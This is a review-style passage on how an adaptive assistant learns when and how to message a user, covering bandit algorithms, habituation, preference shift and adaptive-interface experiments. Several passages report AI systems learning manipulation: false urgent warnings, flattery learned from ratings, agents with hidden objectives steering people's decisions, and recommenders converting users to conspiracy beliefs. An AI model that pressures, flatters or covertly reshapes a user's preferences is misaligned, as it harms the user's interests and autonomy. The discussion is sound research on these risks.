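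A *greedy* system always picks the option with the highest estimate, so it writes in the morning again. As it sends more morning messages, that estimate falls towards the true rate of 0.4, which is still higher than the evening estimate. The evening estimate stays at 1/3 because the system collects no new evidence about evenings. The system would go back to evenings only after an unlucky run, such as four unanswered morning messages in a row, which would lower the morning estimate to 2/7. There is about a 54% chance that no such run ever comes. In that case, Maya gets only morning messages from then on, and the assistant gets on average one fewer reply per five messages than it would in the evening.

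The same thing can happen when a system chooses whom to contact. *A Reliability-aware Multi-armed Bandit Approach to Learn and Select Users* (Li, Hu and Li, 2020) studies programmes that ask households to cut their electricity use when supply is short. If the more willing of two households has not yet responded to a request, its average response rate is zero. Once the other household has responded even once, a greedy system, which always asks the household with the highest average, will never ask the more willing one again.

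*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves a lemma based on the same mechanism. When a learner chooses greedily between two options, the lower of its two estimates does not change. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) extends the result to problems in which trying one option can also reveal something about the others. Under certain conditions, a greedy learner in these problems can get permanently stuck on an inferior "decoy" option, and the probability of this does not shrink over time.

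The remedy is *exploration*, which means trying an option that does not look best in order to learn about it. Most exploration methods are *bandit algorithms*, which repeatedly choose among options and learn only from the result of the one chosen. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Duolingo, the company behind the language-learning app, explains its system with the example of a player who has a bag of tokens, tries many machines, then spends more on those that pay out most often.

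*Thompson sampling* is a bandit algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The assistant keeps a probability distribution for each reply rate, draws one random rate from each, and picks the option with the higher draw. It then updates the distribution for the option it chose. After one reply, the distribution for mornings favours high rates, and a draw of m has density 2m. After one silence, the distribution for evenings favours low rates, and an evening draw exceeds m with probability (1 − m)². The chance that the evening wins is therefore

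∫₀¹ 2m(1 − m)² dm = 1/6

So the assistant tries the evening next with probability 1/6, and one unanswered message can no longer rule out evenings for good. If Maya answers that evening message, the chance of another rises to 3/10, and if she doesn't, it falls to 1/10. Suppose instead that the assistant keeps writing in the morning until it has learned that Maya answers 40% of morning messages. With only one evening failure on record, it would put the chance that evenings are better at 36%, so it would try an evening message about one time in three.

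But the person has to put up with the experiments. Three times of day, three channels and four wordings make 36 combinations, and trying each just three times takes 108 messages. At two messages a week, that takes about a year, and many of the messages reach Maya at bad times or through channels she dislikes. Bandit algorithms usually aim to minimize *regret*, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If the reward is a reply, an unanswered message that infuriated Maya counts the same as one she merely ignored. A designer can reduce the burden by starting from other people's records, as the previous section described, and by excluding any option Maya has refused.

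Deliberate exploration is not always necessary. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) argues that a greedy system, which always picks the option that looks best so far, does well when it has many options and little time. It drops each disappointing option for another, so it explores without being designed to. It beat leading methods in repeats of earlier experiments, though it can still miss the best option. The argument probably applies better to the wording of messages than to their timing, because an assistant may have fifty ways to phrase a question, several of them about equally good, but only two or three sensible times of day to send it.

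### Messages the system never sent

As in the earlier sections, the assistant can't see what effect an unsent message would have had, or what Maya would have done without a message it sent.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, sent messages asking its couriers to work. A model trained only on past messages would have kept choosing couriers already known to respond, and others would never have had a chance to show that they would too. The company therefore used a bandit-like method that also messaged other couriers.

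Duolingo had the second problem. Many learners complete a lesson whatever reminder they get, especially those who have practised every day for months. A reminder that goes only to these learners looks effective even if it does nothing. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder only with others it had sent to the same type of learner.

A *random holdout* deals with both problems. The system randomly withholds some of the messages it would otherwise have sent, then compares outcomes with and without a message. It can't use replies for this comparison, because nobody replies to a message they didn't get. It needs an outcome it can observe either way, such as whether Maya has settled her booking by the deadline.

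Suppose the assistant handles 200 bookings for Maya, half urgent and half routine. It messages her about each urgent booking with probability 0.9 and about each routine one with probability 0.1. A message raises the chance that she settles a booking in time by ten percentage points, from 80% to 90% for urgent bookings and from 20% to 30% for routine ones.

| | Messaged | Settled in time | Not messaged | Settled in time |
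|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 90 | 81 | 10 | 8 |
| Routine | 10 | 3 | 90 | 18 |

Maya settled 84 of the 100 bookings the assistant messaged her about and 26 of the 100 it didn't. The messages appear to add 58 percentage points, nearly six times their real effect, because the assistant mostly wrote about bookings she would have settled anyway.

The assistant can correct this by weighting each case by 1 divided by the probability of the choice it made. With messages, the 81 urgent successes count as 81 / 0.9 = 90 and the 3 routine ones as 3 / 0.1 = 30, for a total of 120 out of 200, or 60%. Without messages, the 8 urgent successes count as 8 / 0.1 = 80 and the 18 routine ones as 18 / 0.9 = 20, for a total of 100 out of 200, or 50%. The difference is ten points, which matches the true effect.

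The weights also make the estimate noisy. Each of the ten routine messages counts ten times, so if Maya had settled one more of those bookings, the 60% would have become 65%. The method also requires the system to record the probability of each choice at the time, and to give every option it is meant to learn about a probability above zero. It therefore can't correct the records of a greedy system, but it can correct those from Thompson sampling as long as every option keeps a real chance of being chosen.

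Holdouts can also harm the person. In the example, Maya had one fewer settled booking, on average, for every ten urgent messages withheld. Withholding a reminder about seats may be acceptable, but withholding news that her flight has been cancelled is not. The assistant should always send such news, even though it then won't learn how much the message helped.

A single-day holdout also measures only the effect of one more message. If months of messages have taught Maya to ignore the assistant, one day without a message won't reveal it. The system would have to stop messaging some people for weeks to detect that effect.

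### Habituation

A bandit algorithm finds the message that works best and repeats it, but repetition can make the message less effective. This fading response is called *habituation*. A system that mistakes it for lack of interest will lower its estimate of Maya's interest, when she is only tired of reading the same sentence every day.

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, separate the effects of relevance and repetition in a recommender system. They write an item's appeal as f(h) × u, where u is its relevance to the person and h is the number of similar items the person has already seen. The discount f starts at 1 and shrinks as h grows. Suppose the assistant has two flight messages with relevance 0.6 and 0.5, and a hotel message with relevance 0.45. If f is 0.8 for a second message of the same kind, the second flight message's appeal is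 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the hotel message should come before it.

When f is known, the algorithm also uses the formula to correct what the system learns, dividing each click by the discount that applied when the person saw the item. A click on the third similar item therefore counts for more than a click on the first. The model includes a second kind of fatigue, in which people are more likely to leave after content they don't like.

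People's responsiveness to a message can also recover when the system stops sending it for a while. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) gives each option a hidden state that drops when the system uses the option and recovers when it doesn't. In one of the paper's simulations, an option at full strength falls from 1 to 0.1 after a single use, then recovers to 0.56, 0.84 and 1 over the next three rounds. The best policy is therefore to rotate among options.

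In this simulation, a standard bandit algorithm settled on one option and did badly. Two methods designed for changing conditions, which discounted or dropped old results, did worse than choosing at random. Discounting old results helps when a person changes for reasons unrelated to the system, but here the system's own choices caused the changes.

Mintz and colleagues then simulated a programme to encourage walking. They used data from a trial of a weight-loss app for people at risk of type 2 diabetes, in which 30 participants received a daily message of one of five kinds, such as information or encouragement. They used the data to estimate how each participant responded, then simulated about three years of messages. Their algorithm produced roughly 1,000 more steps a day than the next best method.

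A real programme would probably gain less, because the simulated people got used to messages in exactly the way the algorithm assumed. The trial also sent everyone the same message each day, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a message from that of, say, good weather. Field trials have since measured habituation to health prompts directly.

Duolingo found evidence of habituation in about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days. Reminders were especially persuasive when a learner had never seen them, but this effect wore off. The company now lowers the score of any reminder a learner has seen recently and spaces out repeats with the same forgetting curve it uses for vocabulary.

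*Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a system that uses records of past notifications to predict how each new one will affect later behaviour, and that can withhold a notification. The system sent significantly fewer notifications than simpler rules did while maintaining the same level of engagement.

Fresh wording can restore the response rate without making the messages any more welcome. People may ignore messages because they have had enough of them, and a system that keeps changing the wording makes the messages harder to ignore. If Maya is responding less to every kind of flight message, she may want fewer of them, but if she is responding less only to the one she sees every day, a change of wording makes sense.

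### Messages that change what a person wants

Repeated offers can put some people off and make others more interested. A traveler who keeps getting offers of seats with more legroom may start to care about legroom. The assistant's model of her preferences would then be accurate at every step, yet she would end up wanting something she had no interest in a year earlier.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines when this process grows without limit. It models a person's interest in an item as a number that changes each time she sees it. In the simplest version, the new interest is (1 + k) times the old interest, plus a constant. Suppose the constant is zero and interest starts at 1. If k is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten exposures and keeps growing. If k is −0.1, it falls to 0.35 after ten exposures and continues toward zero, much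 as in habituation. The same schedule of messages can therefore increase one person's interest and reduce another's, depending on k, a value the system doesn't have.

Jiang and colleagues also consider interest that changes partly by chance. They call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove that this happens under mild conditions. Roughly, it is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. If interest also moves in limited steps and tends to keep going in the same direction, it goes to one extreme and never returns. These results assume that the system keeps displaying the item forever.

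They then simulated five recommenders, each of which picked 5 items out of 100 at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the person's interest in an item one way, and a skip moved it the other way by the same amount. Under every recommender except one that chose at random, both the recommendations and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Better prediction made the problem worse. Interests drifted faster under a recommender that knew them perfectly at each step than under Thompson sampling, which slowed the drift but did not stop it. Adding a little randomness to the perfect predictor sped up the drift, because the system found items that could hook the person more strongly. Larger amounts of randomness slowed it.

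Thompson sampling stopped driving interests to extremes when the pool grew by five new items at every step, the same number the system displayed. A news app could add items that quickly, but Maya's assistant doesn't have an endless supply of new subjects. It could instead limit how often it raises each subject, which Jiang and colleagues also suggest, but the limit would apply even to subjects she cares about.

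The theorems assume that interests behave this way and don't prove it. The simulation also assumed the reinforcement whose effects it measured. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) also objects that Jiang and colleagues treat users and items as independent, whereas many recommenders rely on what similar people liked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that nobody can observe interests directly.

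Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to predict how people's preferences will drift before releasing a system. They train a model on records of what people saw and chose, and use it to simulate how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compare the simulated preferences with the person's initial preferences and with her "natural" ones, which she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The new system then loses points in training for choices that people with those initial or natural preferences would not have valued.

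The test used simulated users whose choices were easier to predict under some preferences than others. A recommender could therefore gain by shifting users to the preferences that made them more predictable. The table gives the total value of the chosen items, as judged by three versions of the same user.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
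| Looks only at the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the happiest users as judged by their current preferences, but by their initial preferences the same items had slightly negative value. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05. That rise is partly automatic, since the penalised system was trained on this sum. A system trained on the learned model, without access to the simulation's true rules, still reached 15.52. This result is more informative because it suggests that records of past behaviour can contain enough information to detect the drift, at least when users are this simple.

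The reference points are debatable. Random recommendations are a strange way to represent how preferences change naturally, as Carroll and colleagues partly concede. The penalty also discourages changes that a person would welcome. Systems that send messages have a better reference point, which is sending nothing. Leaving a group of people alone for months would show how preferences change without the system, although those people would also miss any benefit from it.

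Even a perfect forecast would not settle which version of a changing person the system should serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The paper compares eight possible answers to the question of which version to serve and finds a flaw in each.

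| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Pays the system to make her easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Excuses any influence she has come to approve of |
| The person at the start | Holds her to old wishes, even if she is now miserable |
| The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits little except doing nothing |
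| The person at each moment, counting only the next result | Quick tricks still pay |
| One version that the designer regards as correct | The designer has to choose it |
| Every possible version, none worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

The first answer is roughly what recommenders use when they maximise clicks over time. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100, so converting him gives the highest total score over three or more steps. Before his conversion, Bob would have wanted never to be shown this content, even though he always wants it afterwards.

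Stopping the system from planning ahead removes influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, but it doesn't prevent clickbait. Clickbait is rewarded immediately and damages trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning. An alarming subject line might get Maya to open today's message but distrust next month's, and only a system that looks as far as next month could learn to avoid it.

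### When the response stands in for benefit

All of these methods need a number to maximise, and for messages it is usually a reply, a click or a completed task. Suppose the assistant can ask Maya, "Do you want to keep the new seat?" or warn her, "Answer now or you may lose your seat," even though the seat is safe until the evening. The question gets 50 replies per 100 messages, and a week later she is still happy with 45 of those decisions. The warning gets 70 replies per 100, but she is still happy with only 40 because she decided in a hurry. The system would therefore choose the warning if it counted replies, and the question if it counted decisions she was still happy with.

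A system can learn to pressure people without anyone intending it. A bandit algorithm will send a false warning more often if it gets more replies than other messages, and better exploration only helps the algorithm find the warning sooner. People who write all the messages can leave false warnings out, but a language model that composes its own could produce pressure or flattery that no designer thought to forbid.

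The system could instead measure something closer to benefit, such as whether Maya is still satisfied a week later, but such reports arrive late and many people won't give them. It would therefore learn more slowly, and mostly from people willing to respond. The reports can also be wrong in the same direction as immediate reactions. The standard way to train language models uses people's ratings of finished answers, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this can reward a model for persuading the rater through flattery, a confident tone or leaving things out. In later experiments, language models learned to manipulate simulated users, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering.

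Over a longer period, a system's influence on people can also make their satisfaction a less reliable measure of how well it serves them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of this "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a person's wishes towards whatever suits the system's owner and then satisfies those wishes. If Maya's assistant earned a commission on upgrades and led her to want them, she would honestly give favourable answers to every satisfaction survey.

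### Influence that people accept or ask for

One reply to these worries is that influence is normal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that a system which structures people's choices is never neutral, because it makes some actions easier and others harder. It adds that societies shape preferences deliberately, for example when schools teach self-control or health campaigns discourage smoking. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

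A system can't avoid all influence on its users, but some kinds are more acceptable than others. In the 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues, all three recommenders affected their users' preferences, yet the users would have judged the three results very differently by their initial preferences. Designers therefore need a way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. It cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, though nobody had told the agents which tactics to use.

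Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in a single step and in total. Carroll and colleagues' own answer, the last in the table above, is stricter. It allows influence only if every version of the person the system could bring about would rate the outcome at least as highly as having no system.

Suppose Maya asks her assistant to get her running three times a week. The assistant's objective is not hidden, so its influence is not manipulation under the *DISARM* definition. A limit on change might stop the assistant just as Maya was starting to enjoy running, which she had hoped would happen. The strictest test would probably forbid the coaching outright, because at least one possible version of Maya would prefer not to run.

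By contrast, the legroom offers pass the disclosure test if the assistant openly says that it tries to send offers people respond to, because it then hides no objective. But Maya never asked to become someone who pays for upgrades, a problem that a limit on change would catch.

None of the three tests gets both cases right, but a combination might. A comparison with people who get no messages can show whether Maya's preferences are moving, and her own requests can settle whether they should. The permission record could store a request such as "help me run more" with an end date, so that Maya is not bound indefinitely by an old wish, as Alice might be. The assistant has to ask Maya again when that date comes, but by then months of encouragement may have shaped her answer. Pausing the coaching for a few weeks before asking would make her answer more independent, but she might also stop running.

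## Laboratory experiments on interfaces that adapt to their users

A menu that puts a person's favourite commands at the top works on the same principle as an assistant that learns from Maya's replies. Both use what someone did before to guess what she will want next, and act on the guess before she asks. Menus are much easier to study, because nobody knows for certain which messages Maya wanted. In most of the menu experiments, the researchers told people which command to find, so they could count every wrong guess and measure how much it slowed people down.

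### Menus that rearrange themselves

*Personalizable Directories* (Witten, Greenberg and Cleary, 1983) describes a telephone directory that people searched through a series of menus. The program learned which entries each person looked up and reduced the number of menus needed to reach them. In *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces* (1984), Greenberg and Witten tested such a directory, and people found entries faster with it than with one that stayed the same. Greenberg and Witten called the system highly constrained and warned that the result might not hold for other interfaces.

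Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, asked 63 people to do twelve tasks with a menu in a fixed order and twelve with a menu that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. People who began with the changing menu were significantly slower over the first twelve tasks than those who began with the fixed one. In the second twelve, the type of menu made no difference to speed. 81% of participants preferred the fixed menu.

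The size of the directory may explain why it did better. Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006) that it had over a thousand entries, too many for people to learn where each one was, so rearranging it disrupted little of what they had learned. Adapting the directory could also save more work, because it could spare a person whole menus, while reordering a single list only moves an item up a few lines.

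### Menus that people arrange for themselves

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere let people rearrange the menus themselves, an option the earlier experiments had left out. Twenty-seven students used three versions of a split menu, which has a short section at the top for four items and lists the rest below. In the static version, the four items never changed. In the customisable version, each student chose them by clicking on arrows. In the adaptive version, the software chose two frequently used items and two recently used ones, and could change them after every selection.

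The researchers took 200 consecutive menu selections from the records of an office administrator who used Microsoft Word. They replaced the commands with the names of cities, drinks and so on, so that nobody could benefit from knowing Word. Each student made the 200 selections twice with each menu and could customise the customisable one during the break. The table gives average times for the second round.

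| Menu | Time, all 27 students | Time, the 22 who customised | Liked it best | Found it most frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 307 seconds | 302 seconds | 4 | 10 |
| Customisable | 319 seconds | 301 seconds | 15 | 1 |
| Adaptive | 332 seconds | 327 seconds | 8 | 15 |

The static menu was about 8% faster than the adaptive one, and it was faster whichever menu a student tried first. The number of errors hardly differed. But the researchers chose the static menu's four items knowing all 200 selections in advance, which isn't possible with a real menu. The adaptive menu started with the same four items, so adapting could improve it only a little but could make it much worse. The students who customised their menus also knew the selections in advance, since they had just made the same 200.

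Customising took an average of 142 seconds. The customisable menu saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so a student would need more than a thousand selections to make up the time spent customising. At the administrator's pace, that would take about half a year. The students may have liked the customisable menu for other reasons, such as the control it gave them, and 16 of the 27 believed it was the most efficient of the three.

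Five students either didn't customise or misunderstood how to do it, and four of them had used the customisable menu first. Findlater and McGrenere conclude that making customisation easy is not enough, because people also need to see an example of a better menu. The same may be true of contact settings. On her first day, Maya has little idea which messages she will want to stop, so a page of settings might be more useful to her in the third week.

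### Shortcuts that leave everything in place

The adaptive split menu moved items, so a command could disappear from where a student had learned to look for it. Gajos and colleagues compared this approach with two others by building three adaptive toolbars for Word. The split toolbar copied buttons the user was likely to need to an extra bar and left everything else unchanged. The moving toolbar took these buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main bar, which shifted other buttons along. The highlighting toolbar coloured them magenta.

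In the first experiment, 26 volunteers used all three toolbars and an ordinary one to complete flowcharts, sort quotations and edit posters. They rated the split toolbar significantly higher than the ordinary or the highlighting toolbar. Task times barely differed, probably because people spent most of the time thinking about the work.

In the second experiment, eight researchers clicked each button as the screen displayed it, so they didn't have to think about which one to use. The software predicted the next button correctly 30% of the time in one part of the experiment and 70% in the other, and the order varied between participants. They were significantly faster with the split toolbar than with the ordinary one. The moving toolbar should have saved them more clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach, but its advantage over the ordinary toolbar was not statistically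 significant. With only eight people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call the split toolbar *elective*, because a person can ignore it and work as before. Moving the buttons is *mandatory*, because everyone has to cope with the new arrangement. A text message is closer to mandatory, because Maya's phone buzzes whether or not she wants to look. An elective version would be a list of pending decisions that she could open when she liked, but she might not open it. In the second experiment, when the extra toolbar held the button people needed, they ignored it 7% of the time if the software was usually right and 19% of the time if it was usually wrong.

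### Accuracy against predictability

A simple rule, such as "show the last eight buttons used", is easy to understand but may be poor at predicting which buttons people need. A complex learning method may be more accurate but leave people unsure what it will do next. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested whether predictability or accuracy matters more, again with a split toolbar in Word. They expected predictability to have the larger effect on satisfaction and on how much people used the toolbar.

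The 23 volunteers each worked through four sets of 60 clicks. The extra toolbar held the button they needed either 50% or 70% of the time. In two of the sets, it showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the other two, its contents changed at random, except as needed to reach the chosen accuracy, to imitate a method that nobody could understand. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7.

| Toolbar | Time per set | Used the toolbar when it had the button | Frustrating | Felt in control |
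|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, right 50% of the time | 196 seconds | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Predictable, right 50% of the time | 199 seconds | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Random, right 70% of the time | 176 seconds | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, right 70% of the time | 177 seconds | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy made people about 10% faster, while predictability had no significant effect on speed. Both made people feel more in control. When Gajos and colleagues compared the predictable toolbar at 50% accuracy with the random one at 70%, people found the random one more useful and less frustrating. An unpredictable method may therefore be worth using if it is much more accurate.

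The test limited how much people could gain from foreseeing a wrong guess, because each one wasted only a glance. Eye tracking of 16 participants still suggested a small gain from predictability. People looked at the random toolbar without finding their button 41% of the time, compared with 34% for the predictable one, so they seem to have learned when it wasn't worth looking. The difference might have mattered more if each failed look had been as disruptive as an unwanted text message.

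Participants often assumed that the random toolbar was trying to "guess" or "help". An assistant that explores will sometimes message Maya at an odd hour just to learn whether that works, and she may likewise assume it had a reason for choosing that hour.

### When adaptation pays

These experiments suggest that adaptation helps when the software's predictions are usually right, its errors do little harm, and the user can still foresee what the interface will do.

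The first two conditions depend on each other. Suppose that a glance at an extra toolbar takes half a second and that finding a button there saves one and a half seconds of searching. The glance is then worthwhile if the toolbar is right more than one time in three. If each wrong guess also moved a familiar button and cost the person another second, the software would have to be right more than 60% of the time. (Horvitz's threshold for sending a message follows from the same kind of comparison.)

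The experiments best support the point about accuracy, since both toolbar studies varied it directly. The evidence on how much errors hurt users is less clear. *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (Tsandilas and schraefel, 2005) varied accuracy with two kinds of list, one that highlighted suggested items and one that also shrank the others. Findlater and Gajos report that lower accuracy affected people's error rate with only one of the two designs. They add that the software highlighted items at random when its suggestions were wrong, so the less accurate lists may also have seemed less predictable.

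The case for predictability rests partly on how often an interface changes. Sears and Shneiderman's 1994 experiment rearranged split menus only once per session, and people worked faster with them than with ordinary menus. Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu could change after every selection, and people were slower with it than with a static menu. Frequent change is a plausible reason for the different results, but the static menu in the later study was also much better than the one in the earlier study.

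An interface that adapts without changing its layout may not make people faster. According to Findlater and Gajos, researchers have repeatedly failed to find that colour highlighting does so. People did work faster with a design that shows likely items at once and fades in the rest. But people can prefer an interface that is slower for them to use. When software called SUPPLE fitted the layout to each person's movements, users with and without motor impairments worked faster, but those without impairments preferred the look of the original.

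### Features that people stop noticing

In a later experiment with 36 people, Findlater and McGrenere (2008) compared adaptive menus on small and desktop-sized screens. Accurate menus improved speed and satisfaction, especially on the small screen, but people who used them were less aware of the other menu items, a drawback that timing alone would not reveal. People using less accurate menus were slower but knew more about the other items, presumably because they had to search.

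Researchers measure users' awareness of an interface's features with a recognition test, in which people pick out the features it contained. Findlater and Gajos describe a follow-up study in which accurate menus also made people perform worse on new tasks, so the loss affected their work as well as their memory.

An assistant could cause a similar loss. If it learned that Maya answers messages about flights and then sent her only those, its response rate would be high, but she might never find out that it can also watch for hotel refunds. An occasional message about something else would help both her and the system. Findlater and Gajos similarly suggest that complex software could predict which features are new to a person and likely to be useful.

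### From a few minutes to several months

Each set of clicks in the 2008 toolbar study took people between two and a half and five minutes. The students in Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 study spent about twelve minutes with each menu. These periods are long enough to measure how the interface's wrong guesses affect people and whether people notice the right ones. Because everyone tried every version, the comparisons don't depend on who chose which one.

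Menus also provide evidence far faster than messages do. The students made 200 selections in about five minutes, while an assistant that sends Maya two messages a week would need almost two years to send 200. By then her job and her habits may have changed. The 2025 menu simulation can't show how people react to a menu that keeps adapting to their habits.

The laboratory experiments could not show some of the most important effects of messages. Nobody grew tired of the toolbar over several months or switched it off, and every participant had already agreed to use it. The toolbar changed only when participants clicked, so it never interrupted them. The task also affected what people cared about. In the 2006 experiments, people doing realistic work liked having related buttons in one place, while people clicking as fast as they could complained about having to look in two places. Gajos and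 colleagues therefore expected that people using the toolbars for their own work might react differently again.

The menu experiments are best read as evidence of how much a single wrong guess hinders the user. We can learn little from them about whether a person will still welcome the hundredth message. The most relevant laboratory work on interruptions concerns software that offers help.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

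The Lumière project, which began at Microsoft Research in 1993, studied how a program could work out when someone needs help. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (2013; first presented in 1998) report in *The Lumière Project* that they began with experiments in which experts in another room watched users work in Excel and typed advice to them. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

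The experts could often identify what a user was trying to do, but were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because users took it seriously and often tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and gave more advice of the same kind, so a feedback loop could form within a single session, even with human experts doing the learning. With practice, the experts became more careful. They offered less advice and began it with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x". An assistant could make the same mistake with Maya if it accidentally sent her a hotel offer, saw her open it and concluded that she needed a hotel.

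The Lumière prototype for Excel used a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables linked by probabilities that show how they influence each other. For example, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to search through several menus. But a distracted user may also pause, so a pause alone is weak evidence that she wants help, and a pause after a search through the menus is stronger evidence. Actions counted for less as they aged, at a rate that experts set for each kind of action. The model covered about 40 kinds of problem and could combine a user's actions with the words she typed into a help box.

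The prototype also kept a *persistent profile* of the tasks a user had completed and the help topics she had read, which it stored on the computer between sessions. It used this profile to revise its estimates of what she needed. For example, a user who had made a dozen charts would presumably need less help with the next one.

Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes a program that showed a suggestion in a small window when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold. A slider in the window let users change the threshold to get more or fewer interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it disappeared after a short apology, and the program waited until its estimate of the most likely topics had changed before offering help again. The program thus responded to silence by holding back temporarily, but left users to decide how often it should interrupt them.

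Microsoft's Office 97 included the Office Assistant, an animated character that drew on this research. The assistant kept the Bayesian method for interpreting requests for help but dropped most of what the prototype used to decide when to interrupt.

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Combinations of actions over time | A few simple, recent actions |
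| Words in a request | Combined with actions | Analysed separately |
| Profile kept between sessions | Yes | No |
| Help without a request | When the estimated probability passed the user's threshold | Tips triggered by fairly simple rules |

According to Horvitz, the research team worried that the rule-based tips would distract people. Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) recount in *User–Interface Agent Interaction* that, after complaints about the paper-clip character, Clippit, Microsoft made it easier to hide in Office 2000, and in Office XP it no longer appeared by default.

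Clippit never used Lumière's estimates to decide when to offer help, although people sometimes cite it as proof that software should not try to guess this. The estimates might not have worked if it had. Horvitz and colleagues describe the prototype's design in detail but report no experiment comparing people who had its unrequested help with people who didn't.

### Learning when to suggest, warn or stay quiet

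Schiaffino and Amandi argued that a program should learn how each person wants it to interact with her, as well as what she likes. They proposed an *interaction profile*, which gives the probability that the user wants a particular action in a given situation. The action might be a suggestion, a warning, an interruption or a task done on her behalf. When two meetings clash, for example, one person may want only a warning, while another may want the program to suggest a new time.

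To find out what such a profile should contain, they gave a questionnaire to 42 people. (The paper's count of 39 men and 13 women doesn't match that total.) About a quarter had used only the assistants in Microsoft's software, and answered partly from their expectations. 10% said they didn't mind interruptions at all, and 14% said they would never tolerate them. The other 76% would accept an interruption if it was relevant and important to them.

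Schiaffino and Amandi call this an experiment, but they recorded what people said, not how they behaved when a program interrupted them. Even with the main answer, a system would still have to learn what each person considers relevant. The answers about mistakes are more useful. Nine in ten said they would be more tolerant of errors early on, and 59% were willing to give explicit feedback at first but expected it to annoy them later. If people behave as they say, an assistant should do most of its exploring and asking in the first weeks, although one in ten had no patience with errors at any stage.

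Schiaffino and Amandi (2005), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, then built an algorithm, WoS, to learn part of this profile. It chooses whether to make a suggestion, give a warning or do nothing. For each case it stores the situation, what the program did and how the user reacted. If the program warns that two meetings clash and the user asks for another time, WoS counts the warning as a failure because she wanted a suggestion. This is more informative than a success rate because it records what she would have preferred.

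WoS searches these cases for patterns and gives each one a certainty score:

certainty = 0.8s + 0.15p − 0.05n

Here, s is the share of all stored cases that fit the pattern, and p and n are the shares of the related evidence for and against it. WoS acts on a pattern only if its score is above 0.5. Even a pattern that nothing contradicts (p = 1, n = 0) must fit about 44% of the stored cases to reach that score.

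The formula therefore makes it hard to learn about rare situations. In one of the paper's examples, a user accepts a plain warning whenever a clash involves a meeting called by the boss. The pattern appears in two of six cases and nothing contradicts it, but it scores only about 0.41, so WoS would discard it. Cancelled flights are rare but important for Maya, so with this formula the assistant might never learn how she wants to hear about them.

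Schiaffino and Amandi tested WoS with 30 users of a calendar program, half with the algorithm and half without. Over 14 sessions, the program with WoS more often chose the kind of help people wanted, and it improved with each further stretch of use. The result is encouraging, but the paper reports only a graph of averages, with no test of whether the difference could be due to chance. They also did not test when to interrupt users, the part of the profile that matters most for messages.

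When a user doesn't react, WoS doesn't judge the case. That is sensible in a calendar program, where someone booking a meeting will usually accept or reject the help. But Maya can choose not to answer a message, and an assistant that ignored every silence would learn only from the messages that got a response.

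## Experiments on dialogue systems and robots that adapt how they ask

Schiaffino and Amandi's calendar program only had to choose between suggesting, warning and doing nothing. A program that talks to people also has to choose its words, and a robot that needs help has to choose whom to ask. Both can learn from how earlier exchanges turned out.

### An email agent that learned from its callers

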